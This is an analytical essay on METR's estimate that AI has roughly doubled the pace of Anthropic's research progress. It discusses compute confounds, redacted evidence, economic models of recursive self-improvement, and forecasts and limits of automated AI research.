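In the Haiku 5.5 system card, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

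Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that unreleased models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a single large jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace. The public models alone could fit that explanation, but the unreleased ones also follow the steeper trend. However, there are few unreleased models, and outsiders can't test them.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models. If Anthropic's true rate before October 2025 was about a third higher than measured, its acceleration would shrink from 1.9 to 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case Anthropic's own trend may be the better guide. The gap could also arise because METR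 had access to unreleased models only from Anthropic, and those models raised Anthropic's figure.

Saturation makes recent scores harder to use. On one benchmark, the formula treats a rise from 50% to 60% as the same gain in capability as a rise from 95% to 96.6%. If the benchmark has 200 questions, the second rise is only about three more correct answers, so a few errors in the answer key could hide it or create a false one. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

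The result was higher than some experts had expected. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who models the effects of AI on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased the result.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). With the 1.4 estimate, the figure is about 1.3. Uncertainty about the total acceleration therefore matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI's share.

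The 80% figure is a judgment based partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, which rules out the most obvious alternative. It also found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though it says they are hard to interpret. It believes that other causes played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

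Employees said that AI helped mainly as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" that it may soon. A large enough gain from assistance could double the pace of development while people still made every important decision, so the acceleration doesn't depend on a model that can design its successor alone.

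Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gives AI too much credit. The compute that METR ruled out is the compute for training models. Researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model from Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to (labor)<sup>0.55</sup> × (research compute)<sup>0.45</sup>.

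Labor here includes work by people and by AI. If research compute had stayed the same, labor would have had to grow by a factor of 3.2 to make progress 1.9 times as fast. If labor and compute had grown together, 1.9 times as much of each would have been enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share falls below 50% once the extra compute counts as a separate cause, and that this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

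The same model can be used to test the self-reports. If everyone at Anthropic did 12 times as much useful work with the same research compute, progress would be 3.9 times as fast (12<sup>0.55</sup>), well above METR's estimate. Either the reports are too high, or the company's progress depends less on labor than it does in the model.

OpenAI's experience in August supports the idea that researchers compete for compute. After the company restricted work on its Astra model, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, apparently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

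Still, there may be no single correct answer to how much AI contributed. Suppose labor and research compute both grew by a factor of 1.9, with AI responsible for all the extra labor. Removing only the AI labor would slow progress from 1.9 times the old rate to 1.33 times, eliminating 63% of the acceleration. Progress would slow to 1.42 times the old rate if only the extra compute were removed, eliminating 53%. These shares add up to more than 100% because each input makes the other more useful. And if Anthropic bought the compute because AI gave its researchers more to test, AI could reasonably be credited with some of the compute's contribution too. How the credit is divided matters for policy, because Tadepalli's account supports limiting research compute as a way to slow development.

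A change in training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress has accelerated since 2023 on three of four measures of capability across the field. Reasoning models seem to have driven the acceleration. They brought a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as models that don't write out their reasoning. Several other curves also fitted the individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine the rate of growth precisely.

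This matters for METR's comparison because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, more than halfway through METR's baseline period. Suppose the company's models gained one point a month for 11 months, then two points a month for 8, an average of 1.4 points a month. If they then continued at two points, progress would appear to be 1.4 times as fast as in the baseline, without any new acceleration. The example leaves out the one-time jump, which would have raised the baseline and offset some of this effect, so it shows only how much the choice of dates can matter. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

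### Work that the benchmarks don't measure

AECI mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and training with verifiers works best on those tasks. A company that got better at such training could quickly raise its scores on mathematics and programming without similar progress elsewhere. For example, a small model that GPT-5.6 Sol trained for PostTrainBench beat the developer's own version at function calling but fell far behind it in creative writing.

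Research includes a lot of poorly specified work. Opus 4.8 could do all the engineering on two open-ended research questions, but people who had worked on those questions rejected both resulting papers. An index based on correct answers to well-defined problems would measure the engineering much better than whatever the papers lacked. A doubling on the index therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming twice as useful to research each year, or that the next round of research will speed up as much.

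Growth in AECI could also understate growth in real-world effects, as METR notes it sometimes has. A small rise in reliability can make an agent much more useful on long tasks. On a 50-step task, raising each step's success rate from 98% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 61%, although a test of single steps would show a gain of only one percentage point.

### What Anthropic withheld

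The public can't check most of this evidence. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

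Even the conclusions that Anthropic allowed are hard to assess without the missing details. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it says it is not confident in this assessment, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Without the details, outsiders can't judge whether that understanding is likely to change again.

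Publishing everything would not have settled the matter either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine it. It writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR's access was also limited. Anthropic refused a few of its requests for data, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

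Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a serious reason to withhold details of training methods, but a weaker reason to withhold overall measures that would let outsiders test the estimate without learning how to reproduce the speed-up. Only someone who has seen the removed material can say how easily those measures could be separated from the details.

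An earlier Anthropic report gave a more precise estimate of the speed-up from AI in its private version than in its public one. The public version, from August, acknowledged a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

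A few weeks later, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5, according to thezvi. The rise in published figures from 1.5 to 1.7 to 1.9 isn't good evidence of rapid acceleration within a single autumn, because the first figure is a lower limit and the last includes more models. Together with the private August estimate, the figures fit a pace that was already close to double by the summer.

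Small differences around a factor of two can matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI accelerates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of the main assessment and the policy.

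McCandlish said in his reply that Anthropic would publish in the coming weeks its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against the policy. The analysis would be most useful if Anthropic separated the effect of AI's help from that of extra research compute, and calculated the index both with and without unreleased models. Outsiders could then see how much of the 1.9 depends on each choice, even if Anthropic kept its training methods secret.

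## Whether the gains can feed on themselves

METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, but it may not double again. Better models add to the research effort, while each further gain takes more work because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have studied the same question in industries from farming to semiconductors, and several groups have adapted their model to AI.

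### A model of the feedback

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that such improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. Let R be the research effort, by people and machines together. The model assumes that

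growth rate of A = c × R<sup>a</sup> × A<sup>−b</sup>,

where c is a constant, a measures how much extra effort helps, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

In most industries, better technology doesn't do the research, so steady growth takes more and more researchers. AI software can do some of the research. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. If R therefore rises in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>a−b</sup>. Progress then speeds up if a is greater than b and slows down if a is less than b. The table assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

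| | a = 0.7, b = 0.5 | a = 0.3, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 4 years |
| Time taken by the first ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20 years |

Even the slower case gives a thousandfold improvement in 20 years, with no growth in the number of people or computers. In the faster case, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. No real system can do that, so the formula has to fail at some point.

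Delay is one reason it might fail. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model but adds the delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. If a new AI model takes three months to train, the feedback can't work as the table assumes by the eleventh doubling, because that doubling would end before the new model was ready to help.

Researchers call the ratio a/b the return to research. They can estimate it from historical data because, when growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. If research effort and software efficiency both triple every year, the return is 1, the dividing line between the two cases.

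The ratio a/b determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference a − b determines how quickly it accelerates. Suppose software efficiency starts out tripling every year. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast after about four years. With a = 1.4 and b = 1, the return to research is the same, but this takes about two years.

### When computing power is the limit

Doubling the number of AI researchers might not double the research effort, because researchers also need computers to run experiments. Economists describe this with a formula that combines labor L and research compute K, each set to 1 at the start:

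R = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. The table shows how much R rises when labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Ten times the labor | 100 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
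| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory that already has ten times the labor gains almost nothing from more. Acceleration can also fail at an elasticity of 1, where there is no ceiling. R is then the square root of labor times compute, so with fixed compute, doubling A raises R by only 41%. This halves the effective exponent a from 0.7 to 0.35, which is less than b = 0.5, so progress slows in the faster case from the first table.

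*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It fits two versions of the formula. Labor and compute appear to be good substitutes in the version that counts all research compute alike, but poor substitutes in the version that assumes useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

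A laboratory couldn't easily settle this by watching its own output, because small changes in labor or compute produce similar results in each case. Doubling the staff with fixed compute would raise research effort by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and compute, and note that AI labor would be cheaper than people for this. AI labor would also allow much larger changes. With 100 times the labor, research effort would rise about twofold at an elasticity of 0.5 and thirtyfold at 2, which would be easy to tell apart.

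The elasticity may also change as AI takes over more of the work. In an online comment, Whitfill pointed out that if it falls below 1, progress could accelerate for a while and then fizzle.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought addresses Epoch AI's argument that if labor and compute are complements (an elasticity of substitution below 1), software alone can drive acceleration only until compute runs short. Epoch knew of no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research, so it relied partly on evidence from other industries, where complements are common.

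Davidson and Daniel Eth argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that fixed compute and long training runs would slow the feedback, but that plausible workarounds exist. Better algorithms could be one, because if A doubles, the same processors can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Labor and the number of experiments that can be run then grow together, so R rises in proportion to A even when one is a poor substitute for the other.

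This works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size. If they have to test ideas on models as large as their computers can train, better algorithms don't give them more experiments. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ because of this same assumption, so whether it holds may be the most important thing to find out.

The formula is also doubtful far from its starting point. Someone applying it in 2012 with an elasticity of 0.5 would have concluded that no amount of extra computing power could more than double research effort unless laboratories also hired more people. Few people in the field would accept that conclusion today.

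Training compute could be a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better software doesn't increase capability until T grows. They cite a study that found faster software progress in large models (2.5 times a year) than in small ones (1.5 times), which suggests that some improvements depend on scale. But laboratories may have found such improvements because they expected to keep buying more computers. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of improvement.

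### Whether today's feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists that includes two METR researchers, published a rough calculation in September 2026. They define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. In their model it requires

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of software progress) > 1.

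They set the return to research at 1 because software efficiency, staff and computing power had each been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, on which Anthropic based the one it uses. Across past models, the index rose by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that software efficiency has the same effect, so tripling it would add about seven points.

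For the next tripling to come just as quickly, those seven points have to triple research effort, which takes a gain of 1/6.5, or about 15%, per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff who used Claude Mythos Preview reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is

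ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9% per point. Multiplying the three terms gives 0.56, so a 10% improvement in software would add only about 5.6% to research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It applies to people's own tasks, which are only part of research, and it comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. On the other hand, an average since early 2025 can hide a recent increase. The researchers think the feedback is getting stronger, and cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

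The result depends heavily on how fast software has been improving, which is uncertain. The table shows the result for other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Return to research | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

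With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But that estimate doesn't fit well with the other inputs. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute grew four- to fivefold, as it has since 2010, the index should rise by about 25 points a year. Yet the index took more than a year to rise 16 points between the two Claude models.

### What METR's assessment changes

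METR's November report affects two of these inputs. One is the productivity gain, which staff using Anthropic's best internal model now put at twelvefold. Spread over 16 points, that would be 15.5% per point, almost exactly the threshold. But the internal model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, and if it is 24 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure would be about 10%. If labor counts for only part of research, as in Greenblatt's model, twelve times the labor yields only 3.9 times the research effort, or about 9% per point even over 16 points.

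The most recent gains could still be above the threshold, because the twelvefold figure is double the one for Mythos 5. That doubling would be enough if the newer model were less than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or less than 2.5 points after allowing for labor's limited share. But the polls are too weak as evidence to settle the question.

METR's measurement of capability may matter more, because it puts the return to research in doubt. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so in this model the whole acceleration must come from software. If capability is rising 1.9 times as fast while training compute still grows four- to fivefold a year, software efficiency must be growing about thirtyfold a year instead of threefold. Thirtyfold growth is a lot to infer from one index, and it gives reason to suspect that some of the index's rise reflects better training on the kinds of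 task it measures.

Faster software progress doesn't by itself mean a higher return, because research effort has grown too. But the method that gave a return of 1 assumes steady growth, so it underestimates the return when growth is speeding up. The September conclusion that the feedback was too weak is therefore less secure now. METR's result doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough, because Anthropic kept adding staff and computers throughout. To overturn the September conclusion, a laboratory would have to show that a one-point improvement in its models raised research output by more than about 15% with everything else held fixed.

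### The case for an intelligence explosion

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, makes the most prominent case that the gains could feed on themselves. Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Those who work at AI companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

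According to the paper, only a few thousand people do research on the most advanced models, but a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. Full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers, who would then help build better successors. The paper argues that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months, though it calls its evidence preliminary.

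*“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article by 董, reports that studies of three areas of AI research put the return at about 1.2 to 1.9. If AI research were fully automated and similar returns held, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half is faster than either example with a return of 1.4 earlier in this section, which took two and four years. It would need a larger gap between a and b, or a jump at the start when millions of AI researchers begin work. The range of returns also does not settle the compute problem. If those returns are for labor and compute growing together, and the elasticity is 1 with equal weights, then fixing compute halves the return, and even 1.9 would fall to 0.95, just below the dividing line.

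The paper acknowledges that hardware limits, the difficulty of full automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion. The clearest evidence against its argument would be a laboratory that had automated most of its research but whose software improved no faster than before for each unit of computing power. That would show that the extra AI labor was not having the expected effect.

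Outsiders would need data from the companies to notice this. InfoCom reports that the paper calls for mandatory reporting of how much research AI does, how fast progress is, and how companies divide their research spending. These overlap with the figures Cunningham and colleagues most want companies to publish.

### Forecasts of automated research

Some forecasters expect full automation soon. In May 2026, Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two,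 and then to hundreds of thousands.

Extrapolating Anthropic's data gives different dates depending on the curve used. A straight line through Claude's share in March 2026 (about 1%) and August 2026 (26%) reaches 100% in November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches 99% in April 2027. The share could also level off at 60% if the remaining work is the hardest to hand over, and two data points are too few to rule that out.

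These forecasts are about who does the research, so they could all come true without an explosion. Hundreds of thousands of AI workers would add little if compute were the bottleneck. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. METR's recent estimate for Anthropic is still below a tripling, but it makes the 8% look low.

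Todd's extrapolation will be easy to check at the end of 2027. Earlier warning signs would be a share that stays flat across two or three new models, or agents that need as much human help on week-long tasks as they now need on tasks of a few hours.

### What could stop the acceleration

Agents might quickly use up the improvements they are able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. It may pick a lot on the first day and very little on the second, unless it is replaced by a better robot that can reach higher.

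METR tested something similar with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast. METR gave six AI models the highly optimised program and up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. METR's very uncertain estimate is that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of human work would have gained only about 4%. The test therefore shows that progress had become expensive for everyone, but it doesn't show that agents reach their limit sooner than people. If agents kept finding large gains in programs that experts had already optimised, that would be good evidence against the apple-picking view.

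AI may also improve only some parts of training. The other parts would then limit the gain, as they do when AI speeds up only coding. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the step that hasn't improved accounts for most of the cost.

Hardware is harder to improve quickly than software, because new chips and data centers need factories, electricity and permission to build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more computers, but this loop is much slower than rewriting code. If software progress at one company kept accelerating for a year or more while its supply of research and training compute stayed flat, the argument that hardware limits these gains would be much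 weaker.

Peter Bentley's objection about real-world testing applies mainly to what the improved models could do outside the laboratory. A coding agent can test a change in minutes, while a robot, a medical treatment or a new chip design may take months to test. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. In their model, narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones don't. The opposite result would be for models trained mostly on checkable tasks to improve rapidly at physical or commercial work, with little new data from either.

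Skeptics also doubt that AI can choose good research questions. Anthropic has some evidence on smaller choices, about what to do next in a project. Cunningham and colleagues cite its comparison of Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But it is harder to test whether a model can choose which projects are worth starting.

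In a fair test, agents and people would each propose research questions, every question would get the same budget, and experts would judge the results a year later without knowing who had proposed which question. If the agents' questions did as well as the people's, this objection would be hard to defend. Nobody has published such a test, and at the current pace of development the agents in it would be several generations old by the end.
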